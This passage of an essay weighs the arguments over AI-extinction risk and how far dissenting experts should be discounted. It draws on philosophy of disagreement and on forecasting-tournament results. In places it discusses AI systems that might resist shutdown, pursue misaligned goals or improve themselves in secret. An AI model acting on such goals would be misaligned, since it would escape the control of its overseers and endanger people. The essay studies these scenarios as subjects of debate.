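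Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) explicitly declines to argue about probabilities. It holds that the real counterargument is about framing: the AI industry has taught the public to believe that its products are almost too powerful to control, and journalists then treat its employees as the experts. This is a fair reason not to believe a prediction just because someone at Anthropic made it, but it has no bearing on whether the prediction is true.

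Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors responded in 2023 to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. According to *Future Shock*, they accepted some of the letter's recommendations but said that talk of powerful digital minds distracts from current harms, such as worker exploitation and a flood of synthetic media. This is mostly a claim about what deserves attention, so an Advocate can't fairly call it a failed attempt to refute the case for extinction. But the claim depends on extinction being unlikely, because a 10 percent risk would also deserve a good deal of attention.

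### The reception of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares's book drew both kinds of response. Their central argument uses an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favored humans who had more surviving children, but it produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. They argue that training an AI to do what we want may similarly produce an AI that has different goals, and that if it is powerful enough, it will kill us in pursuing them.

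Several critics responded directly to the book's analogy with evolution. Barnett and colleagues complained that there was no standard argument to respond to, but they still wrote a long reply. They consider the analogy poor evidence about how AI systems will turn out. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an essay by someone who has thought about the subject since 2008, faults the book's evolution argument for implying the opposite of its conclusion. Its author still thinks the conclusion is probably true, and so is not a Skeptic despite rejecting the argument.

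In a long reply to Collier's review, Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, wrote that the book's argument doesn't depend on an AI improving itself extremely fast, because AI systems that became superhuman gradually would be just as dangerous if nobody could make them care about people. If Harms is right, doubting a sudden takeoff isn't enough reason to dismiss the book. But the book gives a fast scenario so much prominence that it is reasonable for reviewers to think it matters to the argument.

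The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* (2026) disputes a smaller step in the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares say that whether Stockfish "wants" to win is a question of word choice, since it will beat you either way. The essay answers that much of their argument makes sense only if AI systems come to have real wants, and that whether they do affects how we should expect them to behave. It also says that Yudkowsky and Soares come from a "community of nerds" known for fever dreams. Since a critic can sneer and still engage with the argument, an Advocate who quotes only the sneer isn't being fair.

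Readers also argued about the book in the comments below a review on Understanding AI. One commenter complained that "doomers" want it both ways, with an AI so dumb that it gets confused about the goals we give it, yet so smart that it can wipe us out. A defender of the book replied that the AI understands what people want, often better than they do, but nobody knows how to make it care. The commenter then made a better objection, that a machine that fails to follow its goals will probably malfunction in small ways long before it could carry out a secret plan. Someone who had seen only his first comment would have concluded that he didn't understand the argument.

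Defenders weren't always so patient. In the comments on Alexander's review at Astral Codex Ten, a reader argued that if intelligence brought power, the smartest people would already be in charge. Someone replied that this had been "rehashed many times", summarized the usual answers, and hoped somebody else would have a link. Another reader said one of the most irritating things about MIRI's supporters was their habit of announcing that they had already had this argument and won. The same reader also objected that an AI can't easily become superhuman at persuasion, because it can only practice as fast as it can try things on real people. A critic who is told the matter is closed may not bother to raise a new point like this.

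### Whether advocates have met the critics' standards

Skeptics have their own version of the engagement test. The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged advocates to publish in peer-reviewed journals and build formal models that others can check, as climate scientists do. In Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he largely endorsed Pinker's complaint that people worried about AI rely on a long chain of abstract reasoning, with one dubious assumption added to another.

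Some of what Cowen asked for already existed. Bostrom's 2012 paper on instrumental convergence appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Minds and Machines*. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published a mathematical proof, at a leading AI conference, that in many simplified environments the best strategy for most goals is to keep one's options open, which usually means not being shut down. But Cowen had a point about how Advocates usually made their case. Dung's *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, published in *AI & Society*, begins by conceding that warnings of extreme risk typically came without systematic arguments, then supplies one.

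Formal work has helped critics as well as advocates. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who think the risk is serious, acknowledge J. Dmitri Gallow's finding that some traditional arguments for instrumental convergence may fail in standard decision theory if we know nothing about the AI's goals. Thorstad's paper against the singularity was also peer-reviewed. Peer review doesn't settle the matter, because reviewers check whether an argument deserves to be published, and good journals publish good arguments for opposite conclusions. A formal model doesn't settle it either, since Carlsmith and the superforecasters put different numbers into the same six-step model and got very different answers.

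By October 2026 Cowen was asking Advocates why they didn't short the market, meaning bet on share prices to fall. One answer is that they couldn't collect their winnings if everyone were dead. Another is that shares can be worth a lot even to someone who expects catastrophe. Suppose AI companies' earnings will grow by 20 percent a year, investors want a 10 percent return, and there is a 15 percent chance each year that everything ends. Since 10 plus 15 minus 20 is 5 percent, a share is worth roughly 20 times its annual earnings, which is an ordinary price. Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and is as worried as anyone, reached the same multiple with his own calculation in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. But in his program notes he titles the next topic "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me". People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so if investors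 generally expected catastrophe, interest rates should be much higher than they are. That suggests investors don't expect it, though they may be wrong.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues in "On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom" that the case looks unbeatable because of how it is built and how it spreads, and that having many unrefuted arguments is not a merit. If a position has 40 supporting arguments and none of them is essential, a critic can spend a month refuting one and then be told that it never mattered much.

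*Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's "A List of Lethalities". It says Yudkowsky lists many reasons to expect disaster but never tried to organize them into a single argument. The post still puts the chance of doom at 2 to 20 percent, which counts as agreement by Chappell's standard.

Advocates can answer that true claims, such as evolution, also tend to have many independent arguments for them. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an outcome can be predictable even when the path to it isn't. Their example is an ice cube in hot water, which we know will melt even though we can't predict where each molecule will go. The principle is sound, but we are sure about ice because we have seen it melt many times, and nobody has seen what happens after a superintelligence is built.

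The charge that their claims can't be disproved fits some advocates much better than others. Critics can test the claims of an advocate who gives dates, publishes a model and says what would change her mind.

### Exchanges that changed a published claim

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous physicist who writes about AI, pointed out a mistake in the timelines model for AI 2027. The model extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, and in one version each doubling in length took 10 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together take only about another 40 months, so the curve reaches tasks of infinite length in less than four years. This happens whether AI systems start with tasks that take an hour or a second, so their actual capabilities had little effect on the forecast.

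Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted some of titotal's criticisms and disputed others. When AI 2027 came out, its three main forecasters gave median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for AI that can do virtually everything people can. By November 2025 they had moved these dates to 2030, 2033 and 2035, citing events and improvements in the model. They have since moved their forecasts much earlier, mainly because they estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company. Titotal was right about a flaw in the model, but that doesn't mean the original dates were too early.

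A journal exchange among philosophers led to a more modest correction. Cappelen and colleagues had estimated the risk from AI by listing four ways humanity might survive: AI progress stalls for technical reasons, people ban it, people align it, or people catch and disable dangerous systems. Leonard Dung objected that they had left out a world with many superhuman AI systems, where the aligned ones keep the others in check. Cappelen and colleagues agreed to add this as a fifth survival story, and accepted that their method gives only an upper limit on the risk, because there may be other survival stories nobody has thought of. If each story has a 20 percent chance of coming true when the ones before it fail, adding a fifth lowers the chance of catastrophe from 41 percent to 33 percent. They doubt the remaining error is very large, because they think their list covers most of the plausible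 ways to survive.

Another critic, Rory Svarc, pointed out that countries have conflicting goals and seek power without destroying one another. Cappelen and colleagues were sympathetic, but replied that peace between countries depends on each being able to hurt the other, and people may have no way to deter a far more powerful AI. Bloggers sometimes change their claims too. In Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, a writer who had recently announced that he was no longer a "doomer" went through hundreds of responses, changed his mind about one part of his argument and defended another more strongly.

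The most striking exchange is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the teams behind those two works published in Asterisk in November 2025. Four months earlier, several of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for predictions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, then drafted a statement from conversations with the others, who rewrote it until it represented their views.

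Its 11 points include some that a casual reader of either side wouldn't expect. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the world won't be normal at all if AI systems that match the best humans at virtually everything arrive within a decade. The AI 2027 team agrees that AI will be a fairly normal technology until such systems arrive. Both sides say that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that a secret burst of rapid improvement inside a company could be catastrophic.

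The two sides still disagree about whether superhuman AI is coming soon. AI 2027 predicts that progress will accelerate greatly once AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that building such systems requires slow feedback from the real world. They also disagree about safeguards other than alignment, which AI 2027 predicts will fail against superhuman systems. Each side can state what the other believes and where they disagree, and neither had to change its mind about the main question to do so.

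Opponents can agree and still be wrong. Both sides expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Less than a year after that prediction, as Alexander mentions in his letter to Pinker, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

Narayanan and Kapoor's priorities have also shifted. In the joint statement, they said they hadn't discussed AI improving itself much because they didn't think it would lead to superintelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put measuring progress toward self-improvement first on their research agenda, though they still expect human institutions to limit how fast AI changes society. In their first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues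 plan to repeat the tests with newer models, so their critics can see whether the results change.

### How far the complaint was true, and how far it still is

In the 2010s, the complaint that critics hadn't engaged was mostly true of the critics the public heard from (Etzioni's poll and Pinker's chapter are typical), but it was never true of all critics. Robin Hanson had debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008 about whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Around the end of the 2010s, Ben Garfinkel and Eric Drexler raised detailed doubts about the classic arguments while working at Bostrom's own institute in Oxford. There were few informed critics, and most were Insiders or close to them, so an AI researcher would have had trouble finding out what was wrong with Bostrom's book.

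By 2026, informed critics had challenged most steps of the basic case, including some critics who used to accept it. Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, read Bostrom at Oxford and was worried about AI in 2016. In Shapira's *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, he says he now expects smaller security failures to give people many chances to learn and fight back before anything irreversible happens. An Advocate may think Korman, Thorstad, Grace and the other critics are all mistaken, but she can't say they have ignored the arguments.

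These critics raise different objections, so for nearly any objection, an Advocate can find a critic who rejects it, much as Trammell's model predicts. This disagreement among critics doesn't refute any of the objections.

Famous people still publish dismissals that miss the main points, and they reach far more readers than Thorstad does. The complaint that critics haven't engaged with the arguments is therefore still true of many prominent critics, though not of the best ones. Premise 1 requires it to be true of most dissenting experts, and that depends on thousands of researchers who have never written about AI risk.

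## Whether failing to engage justifies discounting a dissenter

Suppose premise 1 is true, and most dissenting researchers have never looked at the case for AI risk. By premise 4, their dissent would then deserve little weight. Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over how far people should change their minds when someone capable disagrees with them. Their answers help distinguish good reasons for discounting a dissenter from reasons that assume she is wrong.

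### Disagreeing with an equal

Philosophers usually start with epistemic peers, two people who are equally well placed to answer a question. Kelly (2006) defines peers as people who are alike in intelligence, honesty and thoroughness, and in their exposure to the relevant evidence and arguments. By this definition, a researcher who has never read the case for AI risk isn't the peer of an Advocate who has. If the Advocate has never trained an AI system, she also lacks some of the researcher's evidence.

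Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defines a peer differently. You count a friend as a peer about a claim if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it. Under this definition, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A researcher who has read less about AI risk than the Advocate but knows more about AI could still be as likely to be right.

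Elga argues that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. Imagine that you and a friend watch a long series of horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. If you were 70 percent confident that you were right in each disagreement, then after 100 of them you would conclude that you had been right about 70 times and that your friend was a much worse judge, even though neither of you had checked a single result. An Advocate makes the same mistake if she counts each disagreement with a Skeptic as another error by the Skeptic.

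In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference with a peer can ignore what the evidence supports. If two peers study the same evidence and give a hypothesis probabilities of 80 percent and 20 percent, splitting the difference puts both at 50 percent, even if the evidence strongly supports 20 percent. Kelly thinks they should consider both the evidence and their disagreement, so the one who read the evidence correctly should move less.

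Kelly imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues, who each independently say it is unsound. The proof is correct, but she should still become less sure of it, because she knows that she sometimes makes mistakes.

Kelly's view allows an Advocate or a Skeptic who has judged the arguments correctly to stay closer to her original estimate. As Kelly points out, though, bad reasoning can feel exactly like good reasoning. So even if Kelly is right, an Advocate who wants to convince others that a dissenter deserves little weight needs a reason that doesn't depend on the Advocate being right about AI.

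### The independence principle

David Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), proposes a principle called Independence for testing such reasons. When you assess someone's opinion to decide whether to change your own, you shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind yours.

His main example is a restaurant bill. You and a friend are equally good at mental arithmetic, and you both work out your shares. Your answer is $43 and hers is $45. You can't dismiss her answer on the ground that the right answer is $43, but you can use facts about how each of you reached your answers, for example that she has drunk much more wine than you.

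The objection "they have not read the case" can pass this test. Suppose an Advocate puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent, and a robotics professor puts it at 0.1 percent. He tells her that all he knows about the subject comes from a newspaper article about killer robots, and that he has never considered whether a machine might resist being switched off. She can conclude that his estimate ignores a large part of the case. A Skeptic could agree, because this conclusion doesn't assume that the part he ignored is sound. The same gap in knowledge would also be a reason to discount a professor who had read only that article and thought catastrophe was likely.

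"They read it and were not convinced, so they did not understand" fails. Suppose the Advocate now meets a forecaster who studied the arguments for 80 hours, like the median skeptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, and who also says 0.1 percent. The Advocate replies that nobody who really understood instrumental convergence could be so calm. Her only evidence of a misunderstanding is the forecaster's conclusion, and it is evidence only if the argument is as strong as the Advocate thinks, which is what they disagree about. (This is the circular definition of engagement again, applied to one person.)

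The Advocate could repair her complaint by finding an error in how the forecaster describes the argument. For example, if the forecaster says the argument assumes that machines have a survival instinct, that description is wrong, and people can see this whether or not they accept the argument.

Christensen allows you to infer from a disagreement that the other person has gone wrong, but only in special cases. If you check the bill repeatedly with a calculator and get $43 every time, and your friend claims to have done the same and got $45, you can reasonably suspect that she is joking or unwell. Two people who check sums this carefully almost never disagree, and you know that you aren't joking. People who study AI risk carefully often disagree, so nobody can claim to have a method as reliable as a calculator. An Advocate therefore can't use this inference to discount everyone who rejects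 the basic case, however simple the case seems to her.

Philosophers haven't settled exactly how to state the principle. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples to Christensen's version and defends a revised one. Christensen argues that even people who reject his general view of disagreement need some principle of this kind, because you can't check your reasoning for mistakes while assuming it contains none.

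### When nobody knows what the dissenter has read

Advocates often know very little about the people who disagree with them. A researcher who ticks "1 percent" in a survey may have read all of the arguments or none of them. Whether his answer should change an Advocate's view depends partly on who has the burden of proof.

Christensen compares two rules. Under the strict rule, you should move toward a dissenter's view unless you have good independent reason to think that you are better informed or have reasoned better. Under the lenient rule, you should move only to the extent that you have good independent reason to think that she is as well informed as you are and as likely to have reasoned correctly. He prefers the lenient rule because the strict one would require you to take seriously a man in a foil hat who disputed nearly everything you believe, including your sanity. With so much in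 dispute, you would have no independent reason to discount him.

The lenient rule lets an Advocate give an anonymous survey answer less weight than the opinion of someone who has clearly studied the case. She can't ignore the answer, because she has independent evidence that the respondent knows about AI. The rule also lets a Skeptic give less weight to a stranger's signature on an open letter about extinction.

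Elga uses the example of Ann and Beth to raise a further difficulty. They disagree about abortion, but also about whether people have souls, whether rights are central to ethics, and much else. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so she doesn't count Beth as a peer about abortion. Elga thinks that if Ann tries to set all these questions aside, she has no definite opinion left about how reliable Beth is. Advocates and Skeptics are often in a similar position, since they may also disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether long theoretical arguments can be trusted. If these disagreements are enough to disqualify an opponent, each side can disqualify the other.

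Christensen doubts that Ann has so little to go on, since she may still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with certain arguments. People who disagree about AI have better evidence about each other. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters have been about equally accurate so far on short-term questions. This gives each group a reason to respect the other that doesn't depend on who is right about AI risk, though it doesn't show that they are equally good at predicting extinction.

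### What the dissenter would think if she read the case

An opinion can be useful evidence even when the person who holds it lacks important information. Elga imagines a weather forecaster who has excellent judgment but doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. She gives rain a 5 percent chance. You should ask what chance she would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her figure or ignore it. If she would multiply the odds of rain by 10, your answer should be about 34 percent.

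An Advocate can treat an uninformed dissenter in much the same way. Suppose a researcher who hasn't studied the arguments puts the risk at 1 percent, and studying them would lead him to multiply the odds by five. His informed estimate would be about 5 percent. An Advocate who says 20 percent would still disagree with him, though less sharply than it first appeared.

Premise 4 therefore depends on premise 2. The dissent of someone who hasn't read the arguments loses most of its force if reading them would have convinced him, but much less if it wouldn't have. The Advocate has to estimate how he would have responded from what similar people did, because relying on how convincing she finds the arguments herself would break the independence principle. Some of the researchers Vael Gates interviewed changed their minds about something, while the skeptics who spent eight weeks on the subject hardly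 changed their views.

### How a novice can judge rival experts

Many readers don't trust their own opinion of AI risk enough to judge experts by it. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, calls such a person a novice and compares her to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Asking whether a critic has read the arguments is a bit like asking whether a witness was there. A witness who was absent can't describe the crime, but he may know something else that matters, such as where the accused was that evening.

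Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

1. how well the experts support their own arguments and answer each other's
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what people qualified to assess experts think of them, including the credentials they have awarded
4. whether the experts have interests or biases that might affect their views
5. how often each has been right before

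Track records may be the most useful evidence for a novice. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse arrives on time. For AI risk, a novice can check who predicted the progress of the last few years, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction.

Counting experts can mislead. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all the Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. A count of these philosophers would reflect where they studied more than whether the distinction holds. The same problem arises with people who learned about AI in a laboratory where everyone laughed at extinction, or in a reading group where everyone feared it. Goldman goes further and argues that followers who would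 believe whatever their leader says add nothing to the leader's own opinion. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this isn't true in general, since a follower may, for example, have chosen his leader carefully.

In *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, Snoswell, Shafiabady and three colleagues each answered that question for The Conversation, and three of the five said no. According to their disclosures, Snoswell was on a team that won research funding from OpenAI, while the other four reported no relevant ties. A novice can find this out in a minute but may not know how to use it, because OpenAI sells AI and has also warned about its dangers, so its money could push a researcher either way. She also learns almost nothing from a three-to-two vote.

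The engagement test gets most of its support from the first item on Goldman's list. A novice who can't tell whether instrumental convergence is true may still notice that one expert keeps answering objections while the other changes the subject. When Oren Etzioni responded to Dafoe and Russell, he defended his poll but said almost nothing about the argument. That would reasonably have lowered a novice's confidence in him on this question.

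Elizabeth Anderson makes a similar idea more precise in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*. She argues that citizens can judge which scientists to trust without judging the science, and uses climate change as her test case. One thing she counts against an expert is "dialogic irrationality", which means repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation.

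Steven Pinker's 2026 letter, which raises an objection about a desire to dominate, may be an example of failing to engage. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on such a desire, and if Pinker has never answered it, a novice can count this against him. But she should apply the same standard to an Advocate who still says that critics ignore the arguments. Anyone who repeats that complaint without mentioning critics like Thorstad and Grace is also ignoring a public refutation.

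### Fluency and refutation

The person who performs better in a debate may just be better at debating. Goldman recognizes that experts can learn to sound quick and assured. A critic who pauses and says "I don't know" may look worse than one who confidently misses the point. Suppose the expert who is right comes across better in 60 percent of debates. After watching one debate, a novice who began undecided should be only 60 percent confident that the better performer is right.

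Anderson's criterion also requires someone to decide which claims others have refuted. An Advocate may think that instrumental convergence refutes Pinker's point, but Gallow's work gives some reason to doubt the traditional arguments for instrumental convergence. A novice who takes the Advocate's word that Pinker's point has been refuted is trusting one of the experts she set out to judge.

A reader can check whether the expert has replied anywhere to a detailed, published objection that people outside the objector's own circle take seriously. If he hasn't, that counts against him, but only weakly if he receives hundreds of objections a year. His failure to reply can't show that the objection is correct.

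### Which field AI risk belongs to

The arguments so far depend on a novice being able to tell who the relevant experts are. Nathan Ballantyne, in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), warns about people who are competent in one field and pass judgment in another where they aren't. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, then promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Ballantyne thinks we should doubt that such trespassers are reliable.

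Many questions draw on several fields, as Ballantyne recognizes, and whether AI will cause human extinction is one of them. This weakens the charge, which an Advocate might make, that an AI researcher who dismisses extinction is trespassing on AI safety. You need machine learning to predict what goals training will produce, and decision theory to work out whether a machine with those goals would resist shutdown. Whether companies will take reckless risks is partly a question for economists. Whether an AI could kill everyone depends on biology and on how governments respond.

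Almost everyone who estimates the total risk is therefore trespassing on some field outside their expertise. A machine learning researcher does this when he assures people that governments would step in, and so does a philosopher who predicts how training will turn out. Hinton and LeCun are both experts on neural networks, but both go well beyond that subject when they say how likely AI is to kill us all.

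In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a reply to Ballantyne on the blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. Most critics are outsiders if safety researchers define them, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky are the outsiders if machine learning researchers do. To accuse a critic of trespassing fairly, the accuser has to name a step in the argument and the skill the critic lacks, and she should check that the people on her own side have that skill.

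### Evidence you know about and haven't seen

Ballantyne has also written about evidence that people know exists but haven't examined. A Skeptic may know that Advocates have published thousands of pages she has never read, and an Advocate may know that he hasn't read philosophers' objections. Both have a reason to be less sure of their views.

The fact that a Skeptic hasn't read the arguments for AI risk doesn't by itself show that her estimate is too low. Suppose she puts the risk at 1 percent and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that reading more would raise her estimate to 5 percent. For her current estimate to be consistent with this, she must expect it to average about 0.6 percent in the other 90 percent of cases. If she expects reading more to raise her estimate on average, it should already be above 1 percent.

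But someone who has reason to think the evidence she has seen is one-sided should adjust her estimate of AI risk even before she reads the other side's arguments. An Advocate who has met critics' objections only in essays by other Advocates should expect the objections she hasn't read to be better, and should lower her estimate somewhat. A Skeptic who knows the case for AI risk only from people who mock it should raise hers.

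Someone who doesn't know that the evidence exists is in a different position. In 1973 the philosopher Gilbert Harman gave examples in which evidence that a person lacks seems to prevent her from knowing something. Goldberg argues in *Unpossessed evidence revisited* that, by Harman's own account, her belief would still be justified. So a researcher who has never heard that there is a serious case for AI risk may be reasonable in dismissing the idea, though someone who knows the case can still give that dismissal less weight.

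### Discounting a dissenter isn't evidence for the position

A good reason to discount dissent is not evidence for the view the dissenters reject. Suppose a reader studies the arguments and gives the case for AI risk a 20 percent chance of being sound. She then hears that a respected researcher rejects it. If researchers like him reject sound cases 40 percent of the time and unsound ones 80 percent of the time, she should lower her estimate to about 11 percent.

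Later she learns that he rejected the case without looking at it and would have done so whether or not it was sound. His rejection now has a likelihood ratio of 1, so she should go back to 20 percent and no higher. She should stay there even if she finds that a thousand other researchers did the same thing.

To be more confident than that in the case, she would need a reason to think that people like him are more likely to reject it unread if it is sound than if it isn't. It's hard to see what that reason would be, since their not finding a flaw is little evidence of anything if they never looked for one.

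Krueger's change of mind shows how discounting can work. If he is right that his colleagues' calm had mainly cultural and historical causes, he can stop treating it as the result of careful study of the arguments. But this only returns him to what his other evidence supports. The history he mentions also includes several cycles of AI hype that came to nothing. Researchers who had watched grand predictions fail had some reason to doubt the next one, so their calm still had some value as evidence.

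## How to weigh insiders and outsiders on AI risk

After setting aside researchers who never looked at the case for AI risk, readers still have to decide how far to trust everyone else. Insiders have studied the arguments at length, so they know which objections already have answers. But many started reading because the idea sounded plausible, and people who found it implausible had less reason to continue. A writer for Understanding AI who attended The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, met many people who were "AGI-pilled", or convinced that human-level AI is coming soon, but had a harder time finding people who think AI is practically useless. A poll of the attendees would mostly have reflected who chooses to attend such conferences.

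Outsiders' opinions depend less on whether they liked the arguments, but this is partly because many have never heard them. Outsiders are also selected in other ways. People who think building AI is a bad idea seldom become AI researchers, and superforecasters earned the title mostly by forecasting questions that resolve within two years.

AI researchers may also have career incentives to overstate or understate the risk. A researcher with shares in an AI company could lose money if frightened voters demand strict laws, but the company may also attract investors by seeming to have built something dangerously powerful. A safety researcher whose salary comes from worried donors has a reason not to conclude that the risk is tiny.

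### Base rates and deference

The distinction between Insiders and Outsiders is separate from the one between the inside view and the outside view. Taking the inside view means reasoning from the details of a case, while taking the outside view means finding a class of similar cases and asking how they usually turned out. Both Insiders and Outsiders can take either view. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's project consisted largely of Insiders, and they often started from a base rate, the fate of other species after humans arrived. An engineer who has never read Bostrom takes the inside view if she predicts, from how companies train AI systems, that the systems won't resist shutdown.

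The outside view's answer often depends on the reference class. No prediction that a new technology would kill everyone has come true, although nobody would be alive to record it if one had. But many species of large mammal died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continent. To decide which class AI belongs in, you have to think about the details of AI, so the outside view can't replace the inside view.

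Using a base rate is also different from deferring to someone. Gregory Lewis, in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), imagines that your mother plans to bet tomorrow that Google's share price will fall. You could tell her that she would be betting against hedge funds with better information, that people who day-trade rarely make much money, or that the whole family thinks it's a terrible idea. Only the second is a base rate. With the other two, you would be asking her to give weight to someone else's judgment. So a Skeptic who says that predictions of doom always fail is making an argument rather than deferring to anybody, and an Advocate can answer it like any other argument.

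### Lewis and Yudkowsky on deference

Lewis was arguing against a view that Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the same year in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book about when to trust your own judgment over that of experts. Yudkowsky thinks institutions often fail for reasons a careful outsider can identify. One of his examples is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he judged too tight. Lewis finds this example weak because Yudkowsky took the argument from a recognized authority.

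Lewis thinks that on almost any question, you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally capable person. If Adam is 80 percent sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, who is just as good at identifying trees and has heard all his reasons, is 40 percent sure, a stranger who knows nothing about trees should say 60 percent. Over thousands of such trees, the stranger would do better this way than by favoring either of them, so Lewis concludes that Adam and Beatrice should say 60 percent too. Where there are experts, Lewis, much like Huemer, advises believing them if they agree and having little confidence in any answer if they don't.

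People who reject the experts usually have an explanation for why the experts are wrong. Lewis asks them, "How are you better?" An Advocate may say that AI researchers are biased because they earn their living from AI. But this doesn't help her if her own friends earn their living from AI safety, or if she knows much less about AI than the researchers do. Even if the researchers were hopelessly biased, Lewis would tell her to consult another group of capable people who have thought about the subject. Superforecasters are an obvious choice, and most of them don't share her confidence either.

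Lewis's best point on AI risk is probably about private evidence. If you think you have a powerful argument that the experts haven't heard, you can show it to them. If they barely change their minds, you should lower your opinion of the argument. Advocates have now done this with capable people, and the skeptics who spent eight weeks on the case finished with a median estimate of 0.12 percent. An Advocate who is 95 percent sure that AI will kill everyone needs to explain why her reasons had so little effect. Lewis calls explanations like "the skeptics were unable to understand" suspiciously self-serving.

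Yudkowsky's best point on AI risk is that deferring to others works only if they have thought about the question. In 2010, most AI researchers hadn't considered whether their field could end in catastrophe, so anyone who deferred to them was adopting a barely formed opinion. Lewis accepts that such gaps exist, but he thinks experts in neighboring subjects still usually know more than amateurs. He also thinks poorly of the record of the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, though in the comments he grants it "one big win (re. AI)". He presumably meant that the community took the subject seriously early, since nobody in 2017 could know how AI would turn out.

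Yudkowsky also objects that modesty makes people ignore what they know about themselves. Many people have believed they were far more intelligent than the rest of humanity, and so far all of them have been wrong. If the first superintelligent machine considered only this record, it would have to conclude that it was deluded too. Someone who dismisses Advocates because they sound like a doomsday cult makes the same mistake if he doesn't check details such as whether they publish their reasoning and revise forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

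Lewis says that people with a reputation for being right against the experts resemble venture capitalists, because they beat chance but still lose most of their bets. Suppose one in 50 contrarian claims is true, but one in five of a particular contrarian's claims is true. His next claim is ten times as likely to be true as a typical contrarian claim, but it is still probably false. If the claim is about a diet, you can reasonably ignore it. But if the claim is that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, a one in five chance is as high as the concerned group's final median estimate.

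Yudkowsky's side of this dispute was stronger in 2010, when few researchers had looked at the question, but Lewis's is stronger now that informed critics exist. Lewis's advice doesn't favor Skeptics, though. People who have studied AI risk give estimates from below 1 percent to nearly 100 percent, and someone with little confidence in any of them shouldn't be sure that the true figure is 0.1 percent.

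### Why experts should report two numbers

Lewis suggests tracking two probabilities. One is your impression, which is what you would think if nobody else had an opinion. The other is your belief after taking other people's views into account. If people report only their beliefs, they end up counting some opinions twice. Suppose Adam's impression is 80 percent, and Beatrice moves from 40 to 60 percent after talking to him and reports 60. Charlie, whose own impression is 40 percent, averages 80, 60 and 40 and gets 60. The average of the three impressions is only about 53 percent. Charlie's figure is higher because Beatrice's 60 already reflects Adam's view.

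Surveys about AI risk rarely collect both the estimate respondents reach on their own and the estimate they hold after considering other people's views. If 50 researchers have partly adopted the estimates of three people they admire, a survey of the 50 contains far fewer than 50 independent opinions.

Deferring can also help each person while hurting the group. One commenter on Lewis's essay simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight, with each person hearing the earlier guesses. Individual guesses were most accurate when people relied about 78 percent on the crowd's average and the rest on their own observation. But the more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the right answer. A layperson can therefore defer about AI risk without doing much harm, but someone has to assess the arguments directly.

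### What the forecasting records show

Resolved forecasts are a more direct way to compare the groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Four concerned AI's scores on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

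| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

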